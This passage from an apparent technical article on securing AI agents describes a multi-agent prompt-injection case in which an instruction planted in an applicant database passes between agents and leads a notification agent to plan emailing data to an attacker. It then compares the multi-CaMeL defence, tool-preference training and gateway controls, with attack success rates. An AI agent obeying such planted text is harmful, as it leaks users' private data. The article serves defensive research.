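Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The central agent included the resulting summary in its message to the third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as a request from its user and planned an extra email to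 the attacker.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when it crossed from one agent to the next. The same problem would arise if the shop's assistant copied text from a ticket into a request to another of the shop's agents.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter doesn't let the instruction depend on any tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner can't read the variables. Averaged over five models, attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a separate copy of CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL.

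Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional drop in task completion modest, which is fair for AssetOpsBench, where it averaged 3.2 points. On MultiAgentDojo it averaged 8.7 points, and GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 38.1 to 24.7 percent. Multi-CaMeL also requires the agents to use the same protocol. The courier's agent belongs to another company, so the shop would have to treat everything that agent sends as untrusted data.

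### Training models to prefer weaker tools

Developers can train the model to use less authority while leaving the agent free to plan. Yang and colleagues' training more than halved one model's unnecessary use of powerful tools. Unlike a gateway, such training affects the choice between two permitted tools when no rule favours either. It also reduces the number of calls that a gateway has to refuse. Because the agent can still adapt its plan to what it reads, it avoids the main cause of CaMeL's lost tasks.

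The objection is that training changes how often a model makes a bad choice but can't rule one out. Millstone and colleagues add that the same model would interpret untrusted text and enforce its own limits, so an instruction that misleads it could also defeat those limits. In *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time against SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded at the same rate, though the two may not have used the same underlying model.

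The objection still applies after a perfect test score. All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to 0.4 percent. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Code outside the model can have faults too, like the one in CaMeL's tracking. But once a developer corrects a fault, the correction applies to every later request, whereas a retrained model may still fail on a new wording. Training is therefore a good way to reduce improper attempts, but code outside the model should limit what a successful attempt can do.

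### Matching each limit to a control

| Limit of the gateway | Control that helps most | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A valid request has a purpose the user never had | Human approval of the exact action, with narrower credentials to limit the loss | Mistakes that the user approves without reading, and actions too small to ask about |
| Data influences a request without appearing in it | Agent design that keeps private and untrusted data from the planner | Information that a choice between planned steps reveals, and paraphrases in the chat reply |
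| Code causes effects outside the gateway | Isolation without credentials or network access | Private data in the code's output, and flaws in the sandbox |
| A tool server does more than it declares | Isolation for the company's own servers, and narrower credentials and less data for others | What another company does with data it needs to receive |
| A permitted service has a flaw | Backend checks in the systems behind it, and narrower credentials for the service | Data that the faulty service already holds |
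| Another agent passes on planted text | Agent design that separates instructions from data | Agents from other companies that don't keep the two apart |
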